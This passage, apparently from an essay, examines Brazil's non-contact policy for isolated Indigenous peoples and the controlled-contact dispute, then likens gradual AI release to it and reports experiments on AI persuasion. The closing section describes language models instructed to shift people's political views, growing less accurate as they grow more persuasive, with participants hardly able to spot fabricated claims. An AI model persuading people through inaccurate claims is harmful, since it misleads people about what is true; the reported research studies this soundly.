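That ruling came in ADPF 991, the second of two cases that the Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil (APIB) brought against the government. An ADPF is a complaint that the state has violated a fundamental principle of the Constitution. In the first case, ADPF 709, filed with left-wing parties in July 2020, APIB asked for health barriers around the lands of isolated and recently contacted peoples, and for a crisis team to run the pandemic response. The court granted both. It also accepted that an Indigenous organisation could bring such a case in its own name. According to Aparicio and colleagues, that alone made the ruling a landmark.

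Under Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which Brazil has adopted, states must consult Indigenous peoples about measures that affect them. Officials cannot consult an isolated people without making the contact that the people are avoiding. In 2016, Amorim proposed that the traps and blocked paths FUNAI teams find already express the people's wishes. Fachin's decision in ADPF 991 gave this idea legal force. The state must treat life in isolation as a declaration of free self-determination that is enough for the purposes of consultation, so a company or ministry cannot claim that nobody objected to its road.

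Spikes on a logging road show that people want loggers to leave, and perhaps that they want everyone to leave, but they do not show whether the same people would refuse a doctor. These people may also be avoiding contact because they fear killers who have since gone. Amorim's answer to these objections, which Jabur quotes and accepts, is that outsiders can only guess at motives and should respect the decision whatever the reason for it.

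A better defence may be that officials cannot undo contact with a group that did not want it, whereas a group they wrongly leave alone can still walk to a village and correct them, although some of its members may die of treatable illnesses first.

The decision also required FUNAI to issue use-restriction orders for every reference to isolated peoples outside Indigenous lands, and to keep them in force until demarcation is complete. FUNAI must therefore close the land first and settle any doubts afterwards, the reverse of what happened at Mamoriá. This is a fairly strict form of precaution. Some reports will turn out to be wrong, and in the meantime people with honest claims to the land cannot use it. The court evidently thought this a smaller harm than letting a people die while officials looked for more evidence.

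The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in September 2024 in *Tagaeri and Taromenane v. Ecuador*, its first judgment on peoples in isolation. The case concerned two peoples whose territory in the Ecuadorian Amazon overlaps with oil fields. The court held that a state must act to prevent serious or irreversible harm to such peoples even when the effects of oil extraction on them are scientifically uncertain. It counted contact itself as a harm of that kind, so officials can limit drilling to prevent contact without first proving that a particular well will start an epidemic.

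### The exception that never became law

Congress came close to writing a much looser rule into statute in 2023. Article 28 of the bill that became Law 14.701 required absolute respect for isolated peoples' freedom and required the state to avoid contact as far as possible, but it allowed contact to give medical help or "to mediate state action of public utility". State agents working through FUNAI had to make the contact, though the state could hire private organisations to take part.

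Medical help was an old exception, though the clause did not require a group to be in serious danger. The "public utility" exception was new, and could have covered a road, a power line or a dam. An amendment proposed in the Senate (Senado Federal, *Emenda modificativa*) would have removed the public utility exception and limited medical contact to cases of imminent risk, under a specific plan. The legal office of the ministry for Indigenous peoples listed the danger to isolated peoples' lives among its objections to the bill (Ministério dos Povos Indígenas, *Parecer n. 00028/2023/CONJUR-MPI/CGU/AGU*, 2023).

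President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva vetoed the clause on 20 October 2023. He objected, in reasons printed in Congresso Nacional's *Veto n° 30, de 2023* (2023), that the wording was vague, ignored the risk of disease and would turn a policy of non-contact into one of forced contact. Two months later, Congress overrode many of his other vetoes on the same bill but left this one in place, so the public-utility exception has never been in force. The restored provisions, in Senado Federal's *Lei nº 14.701, de 20 de outubro de 2023* (2023), skip from Article 27 to Article 29, and the law's consolidated text has only the word "vetoed" at Article 28.

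Some of the articles that Congress did restore could still hurt isolated peoples. One denied Indigenous claims to land that the claimants were not living on when the Constitution took effect on 5 October 1988, unless they could prove that a dispute over it was still going on then. This would be especially hard for peoples whose existence the state confirmed only years later. Another article barred any limit on how non-Indigenous occupants used land until demarcation was complete, which is hard to reconcile with restriction orders, whose purpose is to impose such limits.

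The Supreme Court had rejected the 1988 cut-off in September 2023, a month before Lula signed the law, so Congress was openly defying the court. Aparicio and colleagues report that people in several parts of Brazil soon began using the law to justify invasions.

### Twenty-seven years for the Kawahiva

Even governments that support the policy can take decades to carry it out. The Kawahiva of the Pardo River, in Mato Grosso, number about 30. They are probably the survivors of a larger people who retreated after a road brought ranchers, loggers and miners to the area in the 1980s. FUNAI's field teams confirmed their presence in 1999, and a restriction order followed about two years later. The justice minister declared the boundaries in April 2016. Teams took another ten years to finish marking them on the ground, as Levi (2026) reported in *Vitória* in August 2026. The boundaries still needed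 the president's signature.

The delay did less damage to the forest than might be expected. Aparicio and colleagues report that only 21 hectares were cleared inside the Kawahiva land from 2014 to 2023, while a neighbouring reserve lost about 4,400 hectares in 2019–2022 alone. Invaders stripped the forest from Ituna-Itatá, which had only restriction orders. The minister's 2016 declaration gave the Kawahiva land a firmer legal status, which may explain part of the difference. Experienced field staff may also have helped, although those working around the land received death threats. For about 15 years before the declaration, a few dozen people depended for protection on a temporary order and a small number of agents willing to stay.

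In October 2026 the policy's future depended on the presidential election between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, who led the first round with about 47% of the vote to Lula's 45%. *Avanço de Flávio Bolsonaro preocupa guardiões da Amazônia*, published by Diario de Pernambuco (2026), reported that Indigenous leaders were alarmed because they remembered his father's government. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79% to 48.21%, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flávio Bolsonaro rejected the result and called for its annulment.

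Lula's new term begins on 5 January 2027, again with a conservative Congress. He does not need its approval to confirm the Kawahiva boundaries.

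## Contacts that happened anyway

FUNAI can decide not to seek out an isolated people, but it cannot always stop other outsiders from doing so, and the people themselves may walk into a village. Since 1987, contacts and approaches have begun in each of these ways. Who makes the first move determines how much time anyone has to prepare. An expedition can bring a doctor and vaccines, while a family that comes out of the forest meets whoever happens to be there.

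### FUNAI and the Korubo

For decades, the Korubo of the Javari Valley fought off people who entered their land. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they killed 25 non-Indigenous intruders between 1965 and 1997, mostly using pieces of wood against guns. Their enemies organised at least ten hunts, in which they tracked, shot and poisoned Korubo. Xuxu, a Korubo man, recalled white people coming to his longhouse and killing many of his relatives, and said his people had killed fishers in revenge.

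Some years before 1996, a small group split off from the other Korubo and unknowingly moved towards an area that armed loggers and settlers were invading. FUNAI judged that the group was in danger and made an exception to its non-contact rule. Survival International's *Uncontacted Peoples* describes how Possuelo's team camped on the river bank for months and cut trails into the forest to find the Korubo village. The Korubo made the final approach themselves on 15 October 1996, when a few of them came out to meet the team.

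Survival says no Korubo died as a result of the 1996 contact. Its statement deserves some weight because the organisation campaigns for leaving isolated peoples alone and had little reason to make a government contact look good. Officials told National Geographic that more than half of the 350 Matis on the Ituí River, in the same valley, died in the months after government contact in the 1970s. Ivan Arapa, a Matis survivor, remembered everyone coughing and nobody knowing why. By 1996 Possuelo understood the cause, and he was dealing with about two dozen people rather than hundreds.

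The later record is more mixed. Indigenous Peoples in Brazil reports that the group grew by about 50% in the decade after contact, to 25 people. That implies about 17 at the start, but Survival gives 24, which would mean almost no growth. The two sources may have counted different people. The contact killed nobody, but 12 years later, in early 2008, every member of the group had malaria.

FUNAI planned its next expedition to the Korubo more thoroughly. Another group was living near the Coari River, and officials feared fighting between it and its neighbours. About 30 people set out on 3 March 2019, including a doctor, other health staff and members of four local Indigenous peoples. They met and vaccinated 34 Korubo, including three babies, Taipei Times (2019) reported. Xuxu travelled with the team and found three brothers he had not seen for years. Many Korubo had moved away after an earlier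 clash, and their relatives had thought they were dead, according to Fox News' *Brazilian agency reaches isolated indigenous group to reunite them with relatives*.

Bruno Pereira, whom FUNAI dismissed later that year, led the expedition. He said that this kind of work had to be permanent. A second team of 21 was due to relieve the first on 7 April and stay for 45 days, including quarantine, according to Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2019).

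*Better alone than in bad company* says that everyone on such a team must quarantine beforehand, if possible in a forest camp near the meeting place, and wear protective equipment for the first 14 days of contact. After about two weeks, if all is well, the team vaccinates the whole group, but first it vaccinates some of its own members so that people can see what the procedure involves. The team also needs hunters and a supply of familiar foods such as cassava, sweet potatoes and yams, because an epidemic can leave nobody fit to look for food.

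That article credits preparations begun in 2013 with preventing epidemics and deaths in the contacts of 2014, 2015 and 2019. Health workers who helped build this system wrote it, so they were partly judging their own work. They wrote it in 2020, too soon to know how the Coari group would fare.

### Missionaries and neighbours

In Pará, missionaries from the New Tribes Mission contacted the Zo'é between 1985 and 1987, just as FUNAI was turning against such contact. Within months, many Zo'é had died of malaria and respiratory infections. FUNAI expelled the missionaries and set up its own health care in the territory. Two years after the contact, blood tests on 34 adults showed that all of them had antibodies to falciparum malaria but none had antibodies to measles, rubella or chickenpox, which left the survivors unprotected against those diseases.

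The outsiders who make contact can also be Indigenous. The Matis, who had themselves lost many people to contact, lived close to isolated Korubo. In December 2014 Korubo killed two Matis, and a few days later Matis villagers killed at least eight Korubo in apparent revenge. The following September and October, Matis deliberately made contact with Korubo near the village of Tawaya, according to *Isolated tribespeople receiving care after violent contact*. FUNAI officials reached Tawaya in September and stayed to look after the Korubo. They had not chosen when contact happened, but their care was probably one reason nobody died in an epidemic.

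About 60 Korubo settled in villages near the meeting of the Ituí and Itaquaí rivers after contacts in 1996, 2014 and 2015. The Guardian later put the population there at 127. The 60 arrived over almost twenty years and others may have joined them since, so the two figures don't give a simple growth rate. The newspaper found that contact had brought diseases but also more safety from outside threats, which matters a great deal to a people whose enemies had hunted them.

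### People who came out themselves

In June 2014, 35 of the Txapanawa initiated contact on the upper Envira River in Acre. They reported that several of their people had died from gunshots, and others from illnesses with fever, cough and chest pain. The health workers believe these deaths led them to seek contact. FUNAI had kept its distance, but armed men had reached the Txapanawa anyway, and infections probably had too. The agency had closed its base on the same river three years earlier.

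Blood tests supported part of this account. The health team tested 15 people who looked older than 15. None had antibodies to hepatitis A or B, which fits a long separation from other populations. One teenager had antibodies to measles, apparently from an infection caught while the group was still isolated. Six people had anaemia and four were underweight, but no epidemic followed.

Who initiated contact is less clear in the case of Amakaria, her sister Jakarewyj and Jakarewyj's son Irahoa, three Awá who lived by themselves in the forest of Maranhão and hid when they heard chainsaws. Awá from a settled community found them surrounded by loggers and told them to come along or the loggers would kill them, and they went. Sarah Schenker of Survival, who met them at the end of 2015, says in *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato* (Oropeza, 2026) that they had caught flu and tuberculosis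 in the forest and become too weak to hunt. They had nobody else to feed them. They had so little choice that their agreement to go is weak evidence of whether they wanted to leave isolation.

Other visits ended without lasting relations. On 31 October 2024, isolated Mashco-Piro came to the Manchineri village of Extrema, near the Peruvian border, and took machetes, blankets, hammocks and pots. The Manchineri feared a fight and could not go out to hunt or fish. Support organisations sent them food, and FUNAI paid for part of their losses, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Funai não acredita em confronto entre Manchineri e povos isolados* (2024). Neighbours bear much of the burden of a non-contact policy, and compensating them gives them a reason to put up with it.

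In 2025 a young man approached a settlement on the Purus River, in Amazonas, and then went back to the forest. His return is a reason not to treat every visit as a decision to end isolation. One person may want something in particular or just be curious, and he cannot speak for the rest of his people.

### The Awá at Tawari

The largest recent approach took place in Maranhão in November 2026. Servindi's *Avistan indígenas Awá-Guajá en aislamiento* (2026) mentions a brief sighting on Sunday the 15th. On Monday morning, a group of isolated Awá came out of the forest near the Guajajara village of Tawari, where FUNAI runs an access-control post. Villagers filmed the Awá accepting food. By Tuesday the film had spread widely online and the government had set up a crisis room, according to The Brazilian Report's *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (2026). The Awá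 went back into the forest.

Imirante's *Após décadas em isolamento, grupo de indígenas Awá-Guajá se aproxima de comunidade* (2026) says about 15 Awá came, while Survival estimates about 20. Oropeza reports that the Guajajara offered them yams, but EconoTimes' *Brazil Monitors Isolated Awá After Approach Near Guajajara Village* (2026) cites Survival as saying that the Awá asked for yams to take away. The difference matters because people who ask for food to carry home probably need it, whereas those who accept a gift may only be polite or curious.

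Hunger would fit what witnesses noticed. The children and old people looked alarmingly thin, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Indígenas isolados entram em contato com moradores no Maranhão e geram preocupação* (2026). Observador's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026) reported that the visit had been interpreted as a possible call for help, and described the Awá as coming "en masse". The presence of children and old people supports this interpretation, because a group that wanted tools or a look at the village could have sent a few adults and kept its most vulnerable members away.

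Officials were more cautious, saying that a short approach did not by itself show that the Awá had chosen to leave isolation and that the reason for it was still unknown. Diário do Nordeste's *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia no Maranhão; Funai se mobiliza* (2026) quotes FUNAI calling its information preliminary. This caution does not rule out a call for help. Hungry people may want food from their neighbours without wanting to live with them, and they would be expected to take the yams home.

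A FUNAI employee who asked not to be named had warned Brasil de Fato that the Awá of Arariboia were among the most vulnerable isolated peoples in the world, with loggers on their land and a grave shortage of food and water. An observatory for isolated peoples said that FUNAI was doing practically nothing to protect their territory. Schenker told Oropeza that logging dries out the forest and makes it easier to burn, and that the game then dies or leaves. As early as 2002, an Awá man named To'o had said that howler monkeys and deer had become scarce because outsiders had cut down the forest.

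None of this explains why the group went to Tawari that Monday. Survival blamed loggers, hunters and cattle ranchers, and the Guajajara Guardians of the Forest pointed to fires and encroachment. COAPIMA, an Indigenous organisation, said the reports had not linked any particular invasion to the visit. Loggers may still be responsible, because a slow loss of food over many years would have no single culprit.

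Ferreira (2026), in *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia e governo fica em alerta*, reported that the government's situation room was responsible for organising emergency responses, managing any contact and preventing outbreaks. Field teams were already monitoring the Awá, and the government called in staff from the Indigenous health service.

Some news reports, including Correio do Povo's *Indígenas isolados há décadas aparecem em aldeia no MA*, presented the approach as the first in recent history. But according to EconoTimes, the government said it had already activated the situation room in 2025 because of fires and approaches by isolated Awá and other groups. In September of that year, FUNAI found signs of isolated people in burnt parts of Arariboia and pulled fire brigades back because the crews might have met them. If that account is right, the rule against contact made it harder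 to protect the forest that isolated people need to live without contact.

On 18 November the government was still monitoring the area. On the 27th, Melo (2026) asked in *As florestas já não protegem os povos isolados?* whether the forests could still protect isolated peoples. It was too early to rule out disease. Flu symptoms take a few days to appear, so anyone who caught it at Tawari would have fallen ill in the forest, where no health team could see them. Several of the Arara had died that way after leaving Possuelo's post.

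FUNAI has no easy way to help. If doctors follow the Awá group, they override its decision to leave and may bring the infection they are trying to prevent. Leaving food regularly at the edge of the forest would relieve hunger, but the old attraction posts drew people in the same way. Removing loggers and fighting fires would interfere least with the Awá's choices, but it would also take longest, and the children are already thin and need food before the game returns.

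### Two opposite failures

The cases suggest that a policy of distance can fail in two opposite ways. Contact may begin before anyone has prepared for it, as it did for the Zo'é, or help may come late, as it did for the Txapanawa, who had probably been shot at and caught infections before any official knew they needed help. FUNAI can shorten the delay by keeping staff, vaccines and a contingency plan ready, but it cannot choose when contact happens.

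The other failure is to keep away while a people dies out. The clearest example is the last survivor of the Tanaru land in Rondônia, who refused contact and died in 2022. Funai had monitored him for about 26 years, according to its *Política de proteção e promoção dos direitos dos povos isolados*. The policy worked in the sense that he lived out his life on his own terms, but his people died out with him.

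It would be unfair to blame non-contact itself, because the massacre of his relatives began in 1985, about a decade before the monitoring did. By the time monitoring began, contact might have given him medicine or company, though he seems not to have wanted either if it meant accepting outsiders. It could not have brought back his people, who had needed protection from ranchers in the 1980s.

A harder case would be a group of ten or twenty people who are losing members and still refuse visitors. The exception that the sertanistas agreed in 1987 would allow contact with such a group, but it does not settle whether to override the group's refusal. Without contact the group may die out, but forced contact could kill its members sooner.

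Ethnoground, an anthropology blog, argues that a naive policy of leaving isolated peoples alone has become "an act of neglect". It calls the choice between forced contact and no contact a false one, and asks for new rules for when contact is about to happen. The Awá case supports this criticism, because staying out of Arariboia was defensible only if somebody also kept the loggers out, and by several accounts FUNAI had not done so.

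These case reports cannot give the odds of survival under either policy. They do show that a well-equipped team could meet 34 Korubo in 2019 without setting off a deadly epidemic, and that deadly violence could reach the Txapanawa while the state was leaving them alone. But the reports leave out groups that died out unseen and meetings with drug traffickers that nobody survived to describe. Most of the accounts come from FUNAI, from health workers who took part, or from organisations with a position to defend. Nobody can know what would have happened to the Korubo if FUNAI had stayed away in 1996.

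Both failures matter for any rule that keeps people away from AI. Some people would use a powerful system before anyone was ready to deal with the effects, while others might go without help they badly needed. Regulators would also have trouble telling whether the rule was working, because keeping people at a distance limits information as well as harm. Doctors could say that four of the Txapanawa were underweight because they had weighed and measured them. For the Awá, the evidence of hunger is a film and the impressions of villagers who saw them briefly.

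## Satellite evidence and the dispute over controlled contact

Satellites let researchers study isolated peoples without going near them. Many Amazonian peoples clear forest for villages and gardens, and the clearings are visible from space. In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used these clearings to follow eight isolated groups for 10 to 14 years. Only one group was both large and growing. The researchers thought the other seven were close to extinction, and that governments should be ready to contact groups in that position.

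Two of them, Robert Walker and Kim Hill, had already argued for planned contact in the journal *Science* in June 2015. Their editorial started an ongoing dispute with campaigners, FUNAI's specialists and Indigenous forest guards.

### Counting people by their gardens

Five of the eight groups lived in Brazil, one on its border with Peru, one in Colombia and one in Ecuador. The team used a public map of forest loss in which each pixel covers 30 by 30 metres. For each group, they added up the forest cleared each year to 2014. They discarded the 364 cleared patches, out of 806, that were single pixels, because these usually turned out to be errors or perhaps fallen trees.

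To test for growth, they fitted a trend to each group's yearly clearing:

log(A) = a + b · t

Here A is the area the group is expected to clear in year t, and b measures how fast that area changes. The researchers counted a group as growing only if b was positive and its 95% confidence interval did not include zero. To estimate population, they added up three years of clearings, because a garden in this region yields for about three years, and assumed nine people per hectare.

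The large group, in Acre, had about 50 hectares and some 400 people, and it was clearing more land over time. The other seven had between 2.6 and 13.3 hectares each, or fewer than about 120 people. One of these, a Waorani group in Ecuador, was also clearing more each year but remained tiny. A second satellite sensor detected 44 fires, all at the large group's site and 37 of them from 2007 onwards. This supports the finding of growth there, but it is little evidence about the small groups, whose fires would have been too small for the sensor to register.

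The population estimates look fairly accurate where they can be checked. High-resolution images showed 3.8 hectares of clearings for the Txapanawa, for an estimate of 34 people, and 35 came out of the forest in 2014. A Yanomami village in Roraima had 10.5 hectares, for an estimate of about 95. Survival International's *Incredible new photos of uncontacted Amazon tribe* (2016) puts what appears to be the same community at 100.

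### What the clearings cannot show

The evidence that the small groups were not growing is weaker. Some of them cleared only about 0.4 hectares a year, fewer than five pixels in a satellite image, and clouds could hide part of that. A group of 40 people growing by 2% a year would have about 53 members after 14 years, and an increase that small could easily go undetected. The researchers counted a group as not growing whenever they could not prove that it was. Their trend test also did not show that any of the seven was shrinking, although they say that, in hindsight, the Txapanawa had been clearing less since 2008.

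A people can also move out of the study area, or give up gardening and live by hunting and gathering, as several peoples under pressure from outsiders have done. In both cases the clearings disappear even though the people survive. Walker and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it changes their main result. They say most isolated Amazonian populations live in semi-settled villages and garden, but Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) says the vast majority live mostly by hunting and gathering. If Survival is right, the method cannot track most isolated peoples. It would miss the Mashco-Piro, whom Survival puts at more than 750 people in several separate groups.

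The Yanomami village soon became a test of the method. Its inhabitants had left in late 2014, with gold miners nearby, and the study described it as a worst case in which the group might already be extinct. In September 2016, six months after the study appeared, a FUNAI flight found what seems to be the same community living elsewhere. *Rare Photos of Brazilian Tribe Spur Pleas to Protect It* (Wallace, 2016) quotes the FUNAI agent who took the photographs as saying that the people appeared healthy and their gardens were huge.

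The empty clearing had not meant the disaster the researchers feared, but their concern about miners was justified. An active gold strike was 18 miles from the new village, and the Yanomami leader Davi Kopenawa said that prospectors in Boa Vista had been overheard discussing a raid on the village.

### When the researchers would make contact

Walker and colleagues propose that the decision to make contact should depend on whether a group is growing and how well organised the contact would be.

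| | Population growing | Population not growing |
|---|---|---|
| **Contact would be well organised** | Maintain isolation and watch from a distance | Make contact |
| **Contact would be poorly organised** | Maintain isolation and watch from a distance | Improve protection and the contact plan |

This position is more cautious than its critics usually acknowledge. It would leave a growing group isolated no matter how good the doctors were, and it opposes any attempt at contact by a government that cannot organise it properly. But the study's interpretation places seven of the eight groups in the right-hand column, so contact would become the normal recommendation wherever a government could mount a good expedition.

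The table also leaves out two conditions that appear in the text. The authors worry about groups that fail to grow *because of external threats*, and they say that if people refuse peaceful contact, the state should strengthen protection instead. An official using only the table could recommend contacting a stable village of 80 people who had put spikes across every path to keep outsiders away.

Small size is still a danger, because a lone village may run out of marriage partners and one bad season can kill a large part of it. The study suggests that a people has reasonable long-term prospects after contact if it stays above about 30 to 50 members. Several of the seven groups were already near or below that range, so they had the most to gain from a successful contact, but any deaths during contact would also have endangered them the most.

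### The editorial and its critics

Walker and Hill argued in *Protecting isolated tribes* (2015) that isolated populations were "not viable in the long term". Miners, loggers and hunters were invading their land, governments could not keep the invaders out, and the groups were vulnerable to disease, inbreeding and chance events. Walker and Hill concluded that contact would happen anyway and that planned contact would be safer than accidental contact. According to ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, they wanted medical staff and cultural translators on site for at least a year, with enough food and reliable health monitoring.

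A year is too short by the standard of their own mortality study, which called for a team ready to stay for years or even decades.

The editorial said that good care could bring deaths "near zero" and cited four contacts in Paraguay and Peru. The journalist David Hill (2015), in *Scientists Must Let World’s Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions*, objected that one of the four, the Yora, had lost almost half their people within six months. Kim Hill dates the deaths to the weeks after the missionaries caring for the Yora went on leave. The two men agree that many Yora died but disagree about when. Kim Hill takes the case as evidence that care works, while David Hill takes it as evidence of what happens in practice, so a government would need to plan both to provide care and to handle the deaths that may still follow contact.

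David Hill also questioned whether accidents were the main threat. He found that only one of the last five sustained contacts in Peru, with the Txapanawa, might have started by accident. Missionaries, loggers and energy companies had sought out the others, although some Yora say that they made the contact themselves. This weakens the claim that contact is inevitable, at least in Peru, because a government can refuse to sign a gas concession even if it may struggle to stop armed drug traffickers in remote forest.

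FUNAI's specialists, who had seen more contacts than almost anyone, replied in an open letter with 18 signatories, which Jo Griffin reported in 2016. "There is never absolute control in contact situations", they wrote. They added that this holds even when a team has everything it needs, according to Brazzil's *Brazil Scolds American Scientists for Calling for Forced Contact with Amazon Indians*. Possuelo had learned the same from the Arara. The specialists were objecting to contact as a general strategy for protecting isolated peoples. Their letter does not prove that deaths are unavoidable, and FUNAI itself met the Coari Korubo three years later with a doctor and vaccines.

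Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* says of outsiders' attempts at contact, "It's always fatal". That is untrue, because by Survival's own account the 1996 contact with the Korubo killed nobody. Survival's director, Stephen Corry, made a better point in Truthout's *Uncontacted Tribes Don’t Need the “Protection” of Western Anthropologists*. Walker and Hill had written that surviving populations recover quickly after contact, and Corry replied that a people with no survivors cannot recover.

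### What isolated people would choose

Walker and Hill thought people would be unlikely to choose isolation if they knew that contact would not lead to massacre and enslavement. The people interviewed after contact for the satellite study all said that fear had been their main reason for staying isolated. They wanted steel tools and, according to the study, also craved new ideas and opportunities.

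Others who have lived through contact disagree. Wamaxuá, an Awá man first contacted in 2009, told Survival International that he would tell Awá still in the forest, "There's nothing in the outside for you". An anthropologist who favours contact and an organisation that campaigns against it have each collected testimony that supports their case. Neither collection is a fair sample, and neither can include people who died soon after contact.

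A FUNAI trail camera has provided evidence about the Massaco people of Rondônia that does not depend on interviews. In February 2024 it recorded nine Massaco men collecting machetes and axes that an expedition had left in 2021. Before leaving, the men set spiked traps where the outsiders had been, according to Mongabay's *Calls for protection as new images emerge of uncontacted Amazonian tribe* (2025). They evidently wanted the tools but not the visitors. Walker and Hill are probably right that isolated people value steel, but it does not follow that they want to live with outsiders.

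In *Isolated tribes*, a 2015 letter in *Science*, Conrad Feather argued that isolated peoples, not outsiders, have the right to decide if, when and how contact happens. He wanted outsiders to guard these peoples' land, improve public health nearby and have emergency medical help ready. The anthropologist John Bodley, in a letter published beside Feather's, wrote that self-described realists had been predicting the end of independent Indigenous peoples since the 19th century. He called these peoples' long-term viability an open question and warned that contact could leave them among the world's poor.

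Indigenous organisations in South America also rejected the proposal as "dangerous and illegal", according to Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*. Common Dreams reported that Olimpio Guajajara, who leads the forest guards protecting the isolated Awá in Maranhão, said his people would not allow controlled contact because it would be "another genocide". Disease had devastated the Guajajara after contact about a century earlier, according to The Independent's *Forced contact with Amazon people would be 'genocide', tribe warns*. The guards cannot speak for the Awá any more than an anthropologist can, but they know what followed contact for their own people and live with the consequences of the policy.

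### Contact or better-guarded land

Whether a group that is not growing needs contact depends on the cause. If loggers are killing its members or driving away the game, removing the loggers addresses the cause, while contact would leave the loggers in place and add a risk of infection. If the group has too few adults left to have children, protecting its land cannot save it as a people, but contact might, by reuniting it with relatives if it wanted that. Satellite images of gardens cannot show which situation a group is in.

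The best later evidence supports guarding land. JOE's *Incredible photos reveal first look at uncontacted Amazon community*, citing The Guardian, reports that the Massaco people number 200 to 300, more than double the figure in the early 1990s. Their territory has been fully demarcated since 1998. They are nomadic, so a count based on gardens could have missed this growth.

The Kawahiva of the Pardo River are a harder test because there are so few of them. The satellite study listed them among the tiny groups that Brazil had tried to contact. Mongabay reported that a FUNAI expedition in July 2024, which avoided contact, found children's footprints and signs of new families. FUNAI's non-contact policy there includes leaving axes and machetes in the forest every few years, so that the Kawahiva do not go looking for them on farms and meet violence or disease.

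These reports come from the agency whose policy they support, and footprints don't give an exact count of people. The reports cover two territories where FUNAI has kept experienced staff for decades. They show that isolated groups can grow without contact, which the editorial made sound unlikely, but not that most do. At Massaco, growth has brought a new danger because the isolated people now come to the edges of the territory more often to look for more resources.

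Survival International's 2025 report gives a much worse outlook for the rest. It counts at least 196 isolated peoples or groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. By its estimate, more than 90, including 48 in Brazil, could be wiped out within ten years if the threats continue. The organisation has campaigned for these peoples since 1969. It sells the report to fund that work and describes it as part of the campaign, so the figures call for some caution.

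Survival is reasonably open about how it made the count. It accepted a group only if it had at least two well-tested direct accounts or government-verified evidence. FUNAI's standard for confirmation is stricter, and most of the groups in the agency's own records have not yet met it. The total also mixes units, because Survival counts separate groups in Brazil but whole peoples elsewhere. Its estimate in 2000 was 70, and better documentation explains much of the rise since then.

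The ten-year forecast is harder to assess because the note on methods lists the sources for the threats but gives no rule for turning a threat into a date. The report also says that disease typically kills more than 80% of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. Some peoples did lose that many, but the populations in the census study fell by 43% on average after contact.

Survival and its opponents agree more than they admit. Both think many isolated groups may soon disappear, and both blame invasions. If 48 groups in Brazil really have ten years left, and the state does not remove the invaders, keeping away will not save them. Survival says the state must remove the invaders. That would be the best outcome, but a field team still has to decide what to do for a group of 30 people when the police are not coming.

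### Whether a state could keep its promise

Feather's other objection was that oil companies, loggers and governments would use a contact programme to gain access to the land. Peru was supposed to be leaving the Yora's reserve alone, yet it had opened about a third of it to gas extraction. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* says the government approved another 21 wells there in January 2014. A state that broke the simpler rule seems unlikely to behave better with permission to make contact.

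One argument for controlled contact is that nursing 35 people in one village may be easier than keeping armed men out of a million hectares. Walker and colleagues also argue that Indigenous rights are easier to protect after contact, and people in contact can at least report a logging road themselves.

But if patrols lapse, an isolated group may still be able to retreat, as the people of Massaco did, whereas if carers leave a newly contacted group, people can die within weeks and the group cannot get its isolation back. Brazil expelled the Yanomami's medical teams in 1987. *Is It Ethical to Leave Uncontacted Tribes Alone?* (Kluger, 2015) reports that FUNAI could support only half the frontier posts it needed in 2014 and received only 15% of the funding it had requested in 2015. An agency with so little funding could perhaps pay for an expedition, but it could not honestly promise twenty years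 of medical care.

According to the researchers' own table, such a state should improve protection and wait. Much of the dispute is therefore about who decides that a contact would be well organised, and whether that judgement will still be true ten years later. If a Brazilian minister had approved a contact in 2016 because the medical plan was good, the newly contacted people would three years later have been under a government that cut FUNAI's budget and put a former missionary in charge of its unit for isolated peoples. A developer faces the same difficulty when it releases a powerful AI system gradually, as a form of controlled contact, and promises to keep monitoring its effects.

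## Experiments on what talking with AI does to people

A developer that promises to monitor how its system affects people needs to measure those effects. The best available method is a randomised experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to talk with the AI or do something else, then compare the groups. Running such an experiment on contact with isolated peoples would be unethical, so both sides of that dispute have had to argue from case histories. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in experiments with AI, though most had only one conversation.

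### Changing people's minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. They instructed each model to persuade the person on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by almost 12 points. One month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

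Information about the person's background and opinions made the models only slightly more persuasive, by less than half a point. They were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. But the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In 2025 it was still unclear whether models persuaded better than people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported that models were more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the available comparisons and found almost no overall difference, only 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The meta-analysis included few studies, and results differed by model,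 topic and type of conversation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later ran a much harder test, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They tested models as advanced as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against several kinds of human persuader. The strongest were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. The models beat them by 4.6 points on the 100-point scale, and beat ordinary online workers by 8.2. The researchers estimated individual results for 275 people, and none matched the models' average.

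Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

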